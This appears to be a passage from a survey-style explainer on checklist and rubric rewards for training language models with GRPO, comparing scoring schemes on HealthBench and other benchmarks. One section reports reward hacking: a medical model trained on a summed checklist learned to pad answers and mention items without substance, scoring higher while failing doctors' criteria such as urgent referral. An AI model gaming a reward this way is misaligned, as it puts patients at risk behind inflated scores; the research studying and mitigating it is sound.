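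Adding up binary answers also produces a fine scale. Eight equally weighted criteria give nine possible scores, and unequal weights give more. If A, B, C and D meet 8, 7, 6 and 2 criteria, their advantages are 0.99, 0.55, 0.11 and −1.65, so B and C no longer tie. Independent mistakes on single items partly cancel, as in Likert's original summed scale.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge. They report relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with using a plain 1–10 rating as the reward.

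This is weaker evidence for binary answers than it appears. In the method with the best overall results, the judge reads the checklist but gives the whole response a single rating from 1 to 10. This method did better than the weighted sum of yes-or-no answers. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts after training with different versions of the 1–10 rating.

| What the judge sees besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
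|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

The comparison shows the value of writing criteria for each question. These criteria resemble the anchors of a well-described scale. The gain didn't depend on a stronger model writing the checklist. When GPT-4o mini wrote it without a reference answer, the trained policy scored 32.7%. But GPT-4o mini also graded the final evaluation, so the policies may have partly learned what that model tends to score highly.

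Specific criteria seem to help weak judges most. With Qwen 7B as the judge, the checklist raised the policy's score by 4.7 percentage points, the largest gain among the judges tested. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that smaller judges may need more precise criteria, while larger judges can work with broader ones.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tested rewards that combine scores for separate checklist items. AI judges scored the items, with help from programs that check things like word counts. This was the only method compared that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks, and it raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard by 3 points. The result favors checklists over the reward models tested, but doesn't isolate the effect of yes-or-no answers.

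### When the sum rewards the wrong thing

When the reward is a weighted sum of checklist answers, a response can make up for missing something vital by including several minor things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on such a sum can make a medical chatbot worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B this way with GRPO, and its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria, which doctors had agreed on and which training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria include whether the answer makes an urgent referral clear. When the user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

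The researchers looked for the cause by editing the untrained model's answers and recalculating the reward. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. Cutting the length of answers by 42% didn't improve the score on the doctors' criteria, so length wasn't the whole problem.

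Changing how the reward combined the criteria helped. When the judge gave one overall score for the same checklist, the policy recovered nearly 40% of the loss. It recovered about a third when the criteria were grouped and a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it. Grouping removes most of the reward for an isolated detail. If the other two criteria in a group of three each have a 50% chance of being met, meeting the third completes the group only a quarter of the time.

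The full method, ProRubric, uses two to five groups and lists, for each group, a failure that cancels it, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, beating the plain sum on both. However, the untrained model scored much higher on the doctors' criteria, at 54.1.

ProRubric's reward has fewer possible values than the sum it replaced, so a finer score isn't always better. Extra levels help only if a higher score means a better response. The damage also depended on the subject. Two AI judges working without a checklist preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but they almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing.

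*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps all the yes-or-no answers but replaces the fixed points with a statistical model like those used to estimate judges' severity. The model gives more weight to criteria that separate good responses from bad ones, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can get different rewards. Averaged over four datasets, the share of criteria met by the trained policy was 1.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. When training used only the most informative half of the criteria, the policy came within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary GRPO on all of them.

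The method assumes that meeting any criterion is a sign of the same underlying quality. The medical results show how training can make this assumption false. Before training, a reminder to drink water may be a sign of a careful answer, but it no longer is once the policy has learned to add one to every reply.
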